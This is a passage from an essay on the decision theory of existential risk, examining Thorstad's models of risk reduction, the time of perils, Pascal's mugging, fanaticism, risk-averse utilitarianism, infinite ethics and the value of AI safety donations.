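The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. A higher risk means more danger to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Halving a risk of 20 percent does as much good as halving a risk of 2 percent, and removing this century's risk completely is worth one extra century. That is a great deal, but the value of small reductions no longer looks astronomical. With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk by a trillionth of its level would be worth about ten months of one person's life.

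The higher the risk, the less a cut of a given number of percentage points is worth. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth half a century when the risk is 0.2 percent, but only a two-hundredth of a century when it is 20 percent. Longer-lasting cuts help less than one might expect. Removing all risk for the next ten centuries is worth ten centuries, and cutting a 20 percent risk to 2 percent in every century forever is worth 45 centuries.

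### What if the future gets better?

The simple model assumes that later centuries will be no more valuable than this one, although they could have many more people. Thorstad therefore lets the i-th century be worth i, i² or i³ times as much as this one. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries as valuable as ours.

| Growth in value | Formula | Risk 20% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
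|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | fv | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | fv/r | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | fv(2 − r)/r² | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic | fv(r² − 6r + 6)/r³ | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth makes every reduction in risk more valuable, but it raises the value far more for optimists than for pessimists, because most of the value lies in distant centuries that pessimists don't expect anyone to reach. Under quadratic growth, someone who puts the risk at 0.2 percent per century should value the cut about 11,000 times as much as someone who puts it at 20 percent.

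Growth would be cubic if people spread through space at a constant speed in every direction and filled each region as they reached it. Thorstad doubts that they would be so single-minded about expanding. He also points out that the expansion would have to start soon, because at a risk of 20 percent a century, humanity has only an 11 percent chance of surviving the next thousand years.

If value grows exponentially by at least 25 percent each century, or only about 0.22 percent a year, the expected value of the future is infinite even with a 20 percent risk each century. Thorstad replies that no such growth can last. If income per person grew at 2.1 percent a year from today's level, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

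But value doesn't have to grow forever to change the result. In the comments on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an early forum version of the argument, one reader suggested that value could rise steeply and then level off. On Bostrom's figures, a computer built around a single star could support 10²⁵ simulated people, about 10¹⁵ times the number alive now. If humanity finished one around the Sun in a thousand years and then faced a 20 percent risk every century forever, cutting this century's risk by 10 percent would be worth more than ten trillion centuries like ours.

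The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, similarly argues that a spacefaring civilization that lasted only 10,000 years might still create enormous value. I think this exposes a gap in Thorstad's argument, but the objection depends on there being simulated people who are conscious and live well. His models are harder to rebut for biological people, who would need far more room and time.

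### The time of perils

A pessimist can also hope that the danger will pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that many civilizations go through a time of perils, when they have the power to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control it. Those that survive become safe. Thorstad models this as N centuries at the high risk r, followed by a permanently lower risk. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

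fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × S,

where S is the value of the safe future. The first part can never be more than one century. Nearly all the value comes from the second, which is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by what safety is worth. The next table again gives the value of a 10 percent cut in centuries like ours, with a risk of 20 percent until the danger ends and no growth in value.

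| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Lowering this century's risk is worth an astronomical amount only if the danger is short and great safety follows. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day. The first person's danger lasts only a weekend, and a long life is likely to follow, so they should spend heavily on staying alive. The second person's danger lasts a year, so they will almost certainly die whatever they do today and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

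If the time of perils is short, pessimism about the risk can make reducing it more valuable after all. The factor r(1 − r)^(N−1) is largest when r is 1/N, so if the danger will last five centuries, a 10 percent cut is most valuable when the risk is 20 percent per century. If the risk later falls to 0.01 percent, that cut is worth 82 centuries, compared with about 18 if the present risk were 2 percent. The usual belief that a greater danger deserves more attention is therefore reasonable for someone who expects the danger to end soon. Ord had already warned in *The Precipice* that if the danger does not end, a high risk makes it less valuable to reduce the risk in any one century.

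### Why would the danger end?

Thorstad thinks pessimists have given too little reason to expect safety in the future. They usually say the risk is high because technology has become so powerful, but it will probably become even more powerful.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad asks how much this could reduce existential risk. If all countries acted as one, the government of a country with 5 percent of the world's people would have twenty times as many people to protect. It might then care twenty times as much about existential risk, but a pessimist needs the risk to fall by a factor of thousands. More patient institutions, such as citizens' assemblies that represent future generations, would also help, but voters may reject a government much more patient than they are.

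This is a weak way to measure what unity could do. A world agreement might help mainly by stopping countries from racing to build dangerous weapons, which could lower the risk far out of proportion to the number of people represented. But Thorstad is right that nobody has shown how large the effect would be.

Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's economic model among the best arguments for a time of perils. In the 2020 version, consumption creates the risk, and richer societies spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that the technologies pessimists fear most, such as engineered diseases and AI, would be dangerous even if consumption stopped growing. Safety research can also create risks, since a technology for pushing asteroids away from Earth could push them towards it. In the later version, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, technology itself creates the danger, which answers part of this criticism.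 Thorstad also objects that countries may spend far less on safety than would be best, because most of the benefit goes to foreigners and future people. That objection still applies to the later version.

Settling space would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk this century at only one in ten thousand. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. He accepts that settlements light years apart might be safer, but expects them to come too late to help.

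If disasters in different places were independent, a fairly small number of settlements would make extinction very unlikely. If ten settlements each had a 20 percent chance of dying out in a century, the chance of all ten dying out in that century would be about one in ten million. But a hostile AI or a group determined to kill everyone might follow people from star to star, so the settlements' fates could be closely linked. One of the forum readers who proposed the argument from numbers acknowledged this, and added that a larger population has more people who might want to destroy everything.

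Thorstad mentions in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under the control of something able to manage every risk, but says the question is too complicated for his paper. He therefore leaves out the reason many pessimists would give first for expecting risk to fall. In a comment on *The discount rate is not zero*, Shulman predicted that existential risk would probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survived. He expected cheap detection and sterilization to stop engineered diseases, aligned AI to block misaligned AI, and AI police to enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

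These are plausible ways for the danger to end, and AI could end it much sooner than space settlement could. But they make the argument depend on more controversial predictions. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible lacks one of the main reasons to expect lasting safety. A police force that nobody can remove for a billion years might also make the future permanently worse.

### Which assumption needs defending?

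Some of Thorstad's forum readers thought he had put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Humanity could not have survived for 300,000 years if the risk had been anything like 20 percent a century, so a pessimist already believes that the risk has recently jumped. It might now stay high forever or fall again, and one reader argued that neither is obviously more likely. The reader added that few things in life carry a one-in-five chance of death in each of many successive periods, and doubted that someone frozen today who woke in the 41st century would assume the world was still as dangerous.

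Another reader replied that the thought experiment gives you evidence you don't have today. At 20 percent a century, humanity would have only about a 1 percent chance of lasting those 2,000 years, so waking up at all would suggest that the risk had been lower. The reader also noted that the risk could rise and fall repeatedly as people invent new technologies. Thorstad's opponents need the risk to fall quickly and stay very low, which is only one of many possible patterns.

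The risk might not have to fall so suddenly, however. A commenter on *Rule high stakes in, not out* withdrew an objection after noticing that the future can remain enormously valuable if the risk in the N-th century falls in proportion to 1/N. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century, 10 percent in the next, 6.7 percent in the one after, and so on. Humanity would still face a 2 percent risk in the tenth century, but it would have about a 3 percent chance of lasting a billion years. Cutting today's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, would be worth more than 10,000 centuries, even if later centuries were no more valuable than this one. The risk does have to keep falling, but it can fall gradually over many generations.

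### Period risk and cumulative risk

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies these ideas to published estimates. The first mistake he describes is to talk about cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a span of time, when people can usually change only period risk, the chance of a catastrophe in one period. If the period risk is r in each of N centuries, the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − r)^N.

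Even a small risk of extinction in each period makes long-term survival unlikely if it persists. As *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, points out, the Stern Review on climate change assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years.

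Bostrom's hundred million lives came from lowering the risk by 10⁻⁸ in a future of a billion years on Earth. Thorstad points out that for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving those ten million centuries, the period risk r must satisfy

(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10⁻⁸, which gives r ≈ 1.8 in a million.

(Thorstad gives the figure as 1.6.) Many longtermists put this century's risk about 100,000 times higher. So a reduction that sounds tiny seems to require almost perfect safety for longer than complex animals have existed.

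Ord replied in the forum discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that the project Bostrom was evaluating only has to prevent a catastrophe now, not make humanity that safe, because the world may become safe for other reasons. He thought even a one-in-a-million chance of that would be enough. He added that such low risks occur in nature, since nautiluses have survived for about 500 million years.

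Ord is right about what the project has to do, but a one-in-a-million chance would not be enough to support Bostrom's number. If the present risk of 20 percent a century continued forever, lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would save an expected 50 of Bostrom's future lives. A one-in-a-million chance of a safe billion years would add only about a hundred more, while a 10 percent chance would add ten million. The result therefore depends enormously on the probability of lasting safety, which Bostrom's calculation leaves out.

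Even if safety is possible, each generation has to maintain it. Thorstad calculates that if one generation runs a 10 percent risk, a hundred thousand others would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million. Yet no generation can punish a later one for being careless. Ord thought this was among the best parts of Thorstad's paper. He has suggested a constitution for humanity that would give all generations a fixed budget of existential risk to share, leaving less for each successive generation. But it is hard to see what would stop a later generation from changing the constitution.

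### The other dangers

The second mistake is to ignore background risk, meaning the dangers that a project does not affect. Saving humanity from a plague achieves less if a war is likely to destroy humanity soon afterwards. Thorstad's example is a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who imagine spending $250 billion to lower the risk of extinction from biological threats by a relative 1 percent. They assume that, without extinction, ten billion people could live on Earth for a million years, and they use three different estimates of the biological risk.

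The table shows the cost of saving one year of life. The third column gives the cost if the spending lowers biological risk in every future century, and the last two give the cost if it does so only in this century.

| Biological risk per century | Original estimate | Total risk 20%, lasting cut | Total risk 20%, this century only | Total risk 1%, this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2% | $0.13 to $0.50 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 | $25 to $50 |
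| 0.005 to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |
| 0.00016 to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $3,000 to $150,000 |

(Two figures follow Thorstad's formulas where his printed numbers do not: $0.50, which he gives as $5, and $25, which he gives as $13. In the last column, he caps the biological risk at 1 percent, since it can't exceed the total.)

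The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. On the original estimates, biosecurity spending nearly always saves one for less, but it always costs more if the total risk is 20 percent a century and the spending helps only in this century.

Ord objected that a million years is about how long a typical species lasts, and that a permanently high risk is the more contentious assumption. If humanity had even a 1-in-400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus has, that alone would give it an expected future of more than a million years. Another reader asked why a lasting high risk should be more contentious, and called this the main point of disagreement. I agree, so the second mistake is the same as the first, since both matter only if the danger continues.

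Thorstad raises another problem, which Ord found more interesting. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate the average risk and the average length of the future separately, then multiply them. But humanity probably won't last long in the worlds where plagues are most likely, so the product is too high.

### How many people will there be?

The third mistake Thorstad identifies is assuming that the population will stay near the largest number the Earth or the galaxy could support. Demographers expect it to peak this century and then shrink. Women had more than five children on average in 1965 and have about 2.3 now, and in many rich countries the number is well below two. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if the worldwide average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. With 30 billion future lives, Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸ would save 300 lives instead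 of a hundred million.

Groups with large families might eventually reverse the decline, but Thorstad notes that birth rates are falling in those groups too, and that people who grow up in them often want fewer children than their parents had. Washing machines, disposable diapers and fertility treatment haven't stopped the decline so far either. If he is right, persuading people to have more children could do as much for a total utilitarian's goals as preventing extinction.

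Thorstad also tests a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which humanity begins to settle space in a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. On Tarsney's numbers, spending on survival beats spending on global health if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3 percent a century. Thorstad then supposes that settlers spend a thousand years filling each new planet before they move five light years to the next. At this pace, which is twenty times slower, the risk has to be below about 0.15 percent a century for spending on survival to come out ahead.

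Ord replied that allowing for a permanent population collapse would hardly change the expected value. If there is a 99 percent chance of permanent decline and a 1 percent chance that people fill the Earth for a billion years, the expected number of lives falls only by a factor of about 100. Current birth rates are also weak evidence about populations that don't reproduce as we do. Thorstad acknowledges that digital minds designed to expand might fill much more of the available space than humans would.

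### How likely does lasting safety have to be?

Several of these replies rest on the claim that a small chance of a vast future is enough. Chappell (2025) makes the general point in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that if a believable model implies enormous stakes, even 1 percent confidence in it makes the expected stakes enormous, whatever the other models imply. Thorstad had called the arguments for a time of perils inconclusive, and Chappell objects that longtermists don't need conclusive ones. Bentham's Bulldog gives an example. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that humanity can ever become almost perfectly safe, and a 10 percent chance that nothing else kills us first. Preventing a catastrophe today is then worth a hundredth of what Bostrom supposed, which is still a huge amount.

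Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, calls this move the nontrivial probability gambit. His main reply is that we should give almost no credence to most detailed claims about the distant future. For example, we should not give even a 1 percent chance to a future in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever, and we could describe countless other futures. The time of perils hypothesis also combines several claims: that the risk is very high now, that it will soon fall, that it will fall ten-thousandfold or more, and that it will not rise again for perhaps a million years. He adds that if a longtermist meets every objection by dividing the value by a hundred, the value will eventually stop being astronomical.

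Chappell answered that the 1 percent was only an illustration, and that a safe future is far more believable than one full of carols. This seems right, because we can describe several mechanisms that might make humanity safe, and many people would be working to make it so.

Thorstad's own model shows roughly how much confidence is needed. Suppose humanity faces a 20 percent risk in each of five centuries, then lives safely on Earth for a billion years at today's population. A 10 percent cut in this century's risk would be worth about 82,000 centuries. Someone who gives this scenario a 1 percent chance should value the cut at more than 800 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the danger never ends. The scenario stops adding much to the cut's expected value only when its probability falls to around one in a million. Thorstad thinks it is not obvious that the right probability is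 even that high, but assigning such a low one requires great confidence about a subject nobody understands well. Thorstad does show that a claim of astronomical value needs an estimate of this probability, which Bostrom did not give.

### What happens to safety before speed?

Bostrom's 2003 claim is harder for Thorstad to attack, because it concerns the chance that settlement eventually happens. Raising that chance by one percentage point takes more than lowering this century's risk by one point, because humanity must also survive the dangers of later centuries. Suppose the risk is 20 percent in each of the next five centuries and humanity is safe afterwards. Lowering this century's risk by one point then raises the chance of reaching safety by only 0.4 points, from 32.8 to 33.2 percent.

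But the later dangers reduce the expected loss from delay by the same proportion, since an early start is worthless to a civilization that is destroyed before it can settle anything. If the settled future would last a billion years, the one-point cut in risk is still worth a delay of 12.3 million years. Safety therefore still takes priority over speed even if the time of perils is long, as long as it ends. If the danger continued at 20 percent a century even after settlement, the same cut would be worth a delay of only about five and a half years.

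Thorstad's models change which kind of safety a total utilitarian should want most. If the risk is 20 percent a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of reaching lasting safety by 2.5 percent of its current level, while ending the danger a century sooner would raise it by 25 percent.

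## Should small chances of vast value decide what we do?

Some of Thorstad's critics think that even a 1 percent chance of a safe and enormous future makes lowering today's risk hugely valuable. An expected-value maximizer has to reason the same way about far smaller chances. Suppose you can either save a million lives for certain or take a one-in-10²⁰ chance of securing 10³⁸ lives, Bostrom's figure for the simulated people a supercluster could support each century. The gamble secures 10³⁸ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10¹⁸ lives in expectation, a trillion times as many as the sure rescue. It has the higher expected value as long as its chance of success is above one in 10³².

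Yet if you take the gamble, a million people will almost certainly die for nothing. If all eight billion people alive took such a gamble once every second, the first win would take about 400 years on average. Philosophers often call the willingness to take such gambles fanaticism.

This worry arises from Bostrom's claim that "even the slightest effect" on the chance of settling space outweighs any effect on its date. His ranking of safety above speed does not depend on tiny probabilities, because the losses from delay are astronomical too. If the future would last a billion years, raising the chance of settlement by one in 10²⁰ justifies a delay of less than a thousandth of a second. The worry applies to his stronger claim that utilitarians should put "all their efforts" into safety, because helping people today must then be weighed against very small changes in the chance of settlement.

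Pettigrew (2022) gives a more realistic case in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*. A donation to a malaria charity has a 90 percent chance of saving ten children, who would each live another 70 years, so it saves 630 years of life in expectation. The same money spent on preventing extinction lowers the risk by only one in 10¹⁵, but saves about 9,000 years of life in expectation.

### A mugger without a weapon

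Yudkowsky named the problem in 2007, and Bostrom later wrote its best-known illustration, a short dialogue called *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with 2,000 times what is in it. Pascal thinks there may be one chance in a thousand that the man would keep a smaller promise, but he refuses this one because he doubts that the man has that much money.

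The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will use them as promised at one in ten quadrillion (10¹⁶). Pascal values his wallet as much as one happy day, so the mugger offers him 10¹⁸ extra happy days, which are worth 100 days in expectation. Pascal maximizes expected value and thinks twice as many happy days are always twice as good, so he hands over the wallet.

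Pascal could have repeated his first answer, because a bigger promise never makes the deal better if the chance that the mugger keeps it falls as fast as the promise grows. He could also have replied that some other magician might reward him just as richly for keeping the wallet. These are sensible replies to a stranger who can name any number he likes, but they do less to answer Bostrom's argument about space, because the number of stars comes from astronomy and wasn't made up to persuade anyone.

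Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, replaces the magic with existential risk. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He explains that the brewery also makes vaccines, and that it needs another £2 for its electricity bill to finish the only vaccine against a plague that will soon kill everyone. Pascal's descendant gives this story one chance in a quadrillion. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, Bostrom's lowest estimate, the pint saves ten lives in expectation. If humanity has a 99 percent chance of dying out later anyway, the pint still saves a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days. (Balfour's mugger makes it 200, which is a slip.)

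The stranger then warns that every action carries some risk of ending humanity. Driving to one shop might cause a crash with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. The other shop's bright orange packaging might put a future leader in an aggressive mood. These risks are unlikely to cancel exactly, and even the smallest difference between them would matter more than the groceries. A fair reply is that we have good evidence that tracking asteroids helps, but none about which shop is safer. But anyone who gives this reply accepts that a vast future does not justify a project unless there is also good evidence for the project's small effect.

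### The devil's tickets

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that every alternative to expected value also has a serious problem. In their example, you are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten times as many years but is 0.1 percent less likely to work. He then keeps making the same kind of offer.

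| Swaps accepted | Happy years | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Each swap looks like an excellent deal, but anyone who accepts all of them will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking gambles must be reckless, timid or intransitive:

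- **Reckless:** however good a sure thing is, and however small a chance is, the chance is better if the prize is large enough. A reckless person accepts all 50,000 swaps.
- **Timid:** at some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a slightly lower chance of getting it. A timid person might keep the ticket for 10²⁰ years, which works 98.0 percent of the time, and refuse any number of years at 97.9 percent.
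- **Intransitive:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. An intransitive person might prefer each new ticket to the one before but prefer the first ticket to the last. They would pay a small fee for every swap, pay again to get the first ticket back, and then be ready to start over.

Total utilitarians who maximize expected value are reckless about creating happy lives, because they think each extra happy life adds as much value as the one before.

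Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity, though it may sound like common sense, can require us to reject large improvements. Suppose a raffle gives you a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid theory implies that a 9.9 percent chance of saving any larger number is no better. Now change the prize so that a win usually saves 10,000 lives, but one win in a hundred saves only 999. This is clearly an improvement. A second change makes a win usually save 100,000 lives, while one win in a hundred saves 998. After 1,000 changes like this, you have a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise save nobody. Someone who insists that this final raffle is no better than the first must reject at least one of the changes. They would have to turn down a prize that usually saves ten times as many lives to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving one person fewer.

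### What the ways out cost

The philosopher Bradley Monton defends the old proposal of ignoring outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. Expected value is a good guide for someone who takes the same gamble many times, since the wins and losses average out. But Monton argues that each of us lives only once and won't take enough long shots to win one. Wilkinson (2022, *In defense of fanaticism*) finds this fairly persuasive for choices about one's own life but less so for moral choices, because how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people. This reply is good for gambles with a one in a million chance of success but weak for those with a chance of one in 10²⁰, which would rarely succeed even if everyone alive took them.

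The proposal also needs revision, because any outcome becomes improbable if you describe it in enough detail. Ten more happy years could go in countless ways, each with a probability below the threshold, so a strict rule would ignore all of them. Beckstead and Thomas suggest ignoring only the best and worst extremes of what might happen, except to break ties. On this version, you should choose the option that saves the million lives for certain.

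The repaired rule does little to weaken Bostrom's argument, however. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of settling space and a grant raises that chance by one in a trillion. Settlement is likely with or without the grant, so the rule still counts the tiny increase. To ignore the grant, you would have to apply the threshold to the chance that the grant makes the difference. That leads to bad results when many people act. Suppose the threshold is one in a billion, and a million donors could each lower the risk of extinction by one in ten billion. Under that version of the rule, each donor should keep their money, although together they would lower the risk by one in 10,000 and save an expected 800,000 of the people now alive.

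An upper limit on value weakens the argument more directly. If the whole future could never be worth more than a trillion of today's lives, a one in 10²⁰ chance of the best possible future would be worth only a hundred-millionth of a life. Lowering the risk of extinction by more than one in a million would still be worth more than saving a million people. A total utilitarian could therefore still care strongly about existential risk but would no longer have to pursue very small reductions in it.

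The drawback of timid theories is that they make our choices depend on distant facts, as MacAskill and Assadi noted, and Beckstead and Thomas show how extreme this can be. They imagine a galaxy that we cannot affect and that may already be full of happy people. One plan has a tiny chance of creating some happy lives here, but only if that galaxy is empty. Another plan has a trillion times the chance of creating a trillion times as many lives, but only if the galaxy is full. The second plan seems far better, but a timid theory can imply that it is no better than the first. This can happen if a full galaxy already brings the universe close to the limit on value, so that the extra lives add almost nothing.

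Wilkinson would rather accept fanaticism. In his main example, you can give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly save one life with bednets, or to research on computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has perhaps a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson's intuition is against the research, but he distrusts human intuitions about small chances. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. These studies show that people wrongly ignore chances of 1 percent, which is weak evidence that they are also wrong to ignore chances of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

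Wilkinson's better arguments are about what happens if we reject fanaticism. We would have to refuse attractive swaps like the devil's, and we would sometimes have to fail to rank two gambles the way we already know we would if we learned more.

A total utilitarian can keep Bostrom's conclusion by accepting fanaticism, but fanaticism may then undermine it. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite good, however small, above every finite good. A fanatic should then give up a settled supercluster for a slightly better chance of an infinite good through positronium. Preventing extinction might still be the best way to reach an infinite future, but a fanatic would need a separate argument for that, since Bostrom's star counts would no longer matter.

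*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post on the devil's tickets, recommends setting decision theory aside when the values become huge, as people have done for most of history. Most people would probably respond to the devil this way. But the recommendation leaves open how large the values must be, and someone who stops calculating before 10³⁸ lives also gives up Bostrom's reason for putting safety first.

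### Would a cautious utilitarian prefer extinction?

Dislike of risk might seem a more ordinary reason to refuse long shots. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, shows that it can lead a total utilitarian to a much stranger conclusion. He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which the weight of an outcome depends on how it ranks among the possibilities as well as on how likely it is:

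weight = R(chance of this outcome or a better one) − R(chance of a better one).

If R(x) = x, this is ordinary expected value. If R(x) = x^1.5, worse outcomes get more weight and better ones less. A birdwatcher with this attitude would value an even chance of seeing 100 new species or none about as much as seeing 35 for certain.

Pettigrew considers four futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy life. The last column applies R(x) = x^1.5.

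| Future | Value | Probability | Cautious weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Suppose a donation lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 and makes the other futures proportionally more likely. An expected-value maximizer should welcome it, because it adds about a billion happy years in expectation. The cautious person gives the miserable future nearly five times the weight of the happy one, so on their view the donation does more harm than good, and they should prefer a charity that works for a painless end to humanity.

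Pettigrew thinks this may be the right advice for bolder utilitarians too. He imagines eight climbers roped together, three of whom would rather turn back than risk a serious fall. He argues that the leader, who cannot consult them, should turn back, because people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. He does not conclude that anyone should hasten extinction, and he leaves open whether his result is instead a reason to reject total utilitarianism.

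Pettigrew's result depends heavily on how unlikely he makes the happy future. Raising a probability to the power of 1.5 divides a one in 100,000 chance by more than 300, but divides a 10 percent chance by only about three. If the happy future had a 10 percent chance and the miserable one a 0.1 percent chance, the happy future would still be a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but the same cautious person should clearly pay to prevent extinction. His argument is therefore a serious problem mainly for people who think a great future is very unlikely.

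Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that we should adopt other people's attitudes to risk at all. Many people will share the intuition that the lead climber should turn back, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to expose others to serious harm without their consent would explain it more naturally. They do not claim that this duty exists, but it would also explain the intuition that a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without asking how cautious the patient is in general.

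They add that our choices affect future people's attitudes to risk. Suppose a couple can have a cautious child now, whose life may go very well or very badly, or a bold child later, whose life will certainly be satisfactory. The cautious child would have wanted them to wait, and the bold child would have wanted them to take the gamble, so whichever child they have, they should have had the other one.

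Finally, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that extinction is a poor way to avoid a miserable future. However cautious we are, it would be better to replace some of the chance of misery with a chance of happiness, for example by preventing permanent totalitarianism. Hardly anyone would agree to stop having children, so a campaign for extinction would probably need war or dangerous technology, which could make a miserable future more likely. This is a strong reason not to fund Pettigrew's imaginary charity, but it does not show that a cautious utilitarian should pay to prevent extinction, since they might do better to try to make the future less bad.

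### If the universe is already infinite

Bostrom's argument depends on the future being vast but finite. If space is infinite and enough of it is inhabited, there are already infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones. Adding 10³⁸ good lives would not change either total. Bostrom set infinite value aside in 2003 but returned to it in *Infinite Ethics*, where he argued that it threatens to make a total utilitarian indifferent between all possible actions.

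Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an infinite world*, point out that this is especially awkward for longtermists, whose case depends on the size of the future. Some solutions also weaken that case. For example, discounting later value at a constant rate can make an infinite total finite, but it gives the far future almost no weight.

A 2025 version of *Eternal futures and finite agency* describes a more promising solution, which is that people can still affect finite parts of an infinite world. If two actions have the same results everywhere except in one supercluster, it seems reasonable to compare what happens there and ignore the rest. On the standard model of cosmology, we can never affect more than about 20 billion galaxies, so this solution would cover most of the choices Bostrom discusses. It would not cover a choice like Wilkinson's positronium research, where life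 might continue forever and the difference between two actions could be infinite.

The essay *On infinite ethics* concludes that no simple form of utilitarianism can handle infinities, but its practical advice is close to Bostrom's. It recommends helping civilization become wise and technologically mature, so that people who understand infinity better can decide what to do about it. This reason for safety does not depend on counting lives, but it does require our descendants to become wise.

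In *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care* (2014), Wei Dai raised the opposite worry, that our universe may be too small. Dai starts from the moral parliament, in which each ethical theory holds some votes. Suppose the theories could bargain before anyone knew how much computation the universe allowed. The total utilitarian would trade all its votes in a small universe for a few more in an enormous one, where each vote could create far more value. Our universe seems to be one of the small ones, so perhaps the utilitarian should now act as if that bargain had been made and let the other theories decide.

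*Beyond Astronomical Waste* returns to this argument, accepts that a total utilitarian may reject it, and suggests also looking for ways to create value outside our universe. Nobody made the bargain, so the argument should persuade only people who think they ought to keep agreements they would have made but didn't. Even then, it reduces the weight they should give total utilitarianism in their decisions, and it gives the total utilitarian no reason to put speed before safety.

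### How small is the chance that a donation helps?

Many people who work on AI safety reply that the probabilities they act on are not tiny. The forecast behind Gan's 2026 model put the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent if AI development goes at full speed, and Greaves and MacAskill assumed at least 0.1 percent this century. Even the lower figure is about a trillion times the chance that Pascal gave the mugger's story, give or take a factor of about ten. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* adds that the case for working on such risks is not fundamentally different from the case for voting, which people do not usually consider an example of Pascal's mugging.

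But a donor also needs to know the chance that their own money prevents the catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that a billion dollars would remove 1 percent of the risk. If smaller sums reduce the risk proportionally, the chances are as follows.

| Amount | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 75% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1.3 billion |
| $160 million | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 830 |
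| $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 130 |

The donation in the middle row is the size of Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. Raising the estimated risk from 0.1 to 75 percent makes every donation 750 times as likely to matter, but a $100 donation is very unlikely to matter at either estimate.

The comparison with voting suggests that acting on such small chances may be acceptable. One vote rarely decides an election, but votes add up, and so do donations. If the risk is 75 percent, ten million people who each gave $100 would together have one chance in 130 of preventing the catastrophe. Pascal's mugger is different because, if he is lying, it would achieve nothing for more people to hand over their wallets.

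However, people understand how votes decide an election far better than they understand how money reduces the risk from AI. The 1 percent is a guess. If the research achieves nothing, a donor's chance of preventing a catastrophe is zero, however likely the catastrophe is. If the research also makes AI more capable, the donation could increase the danger.

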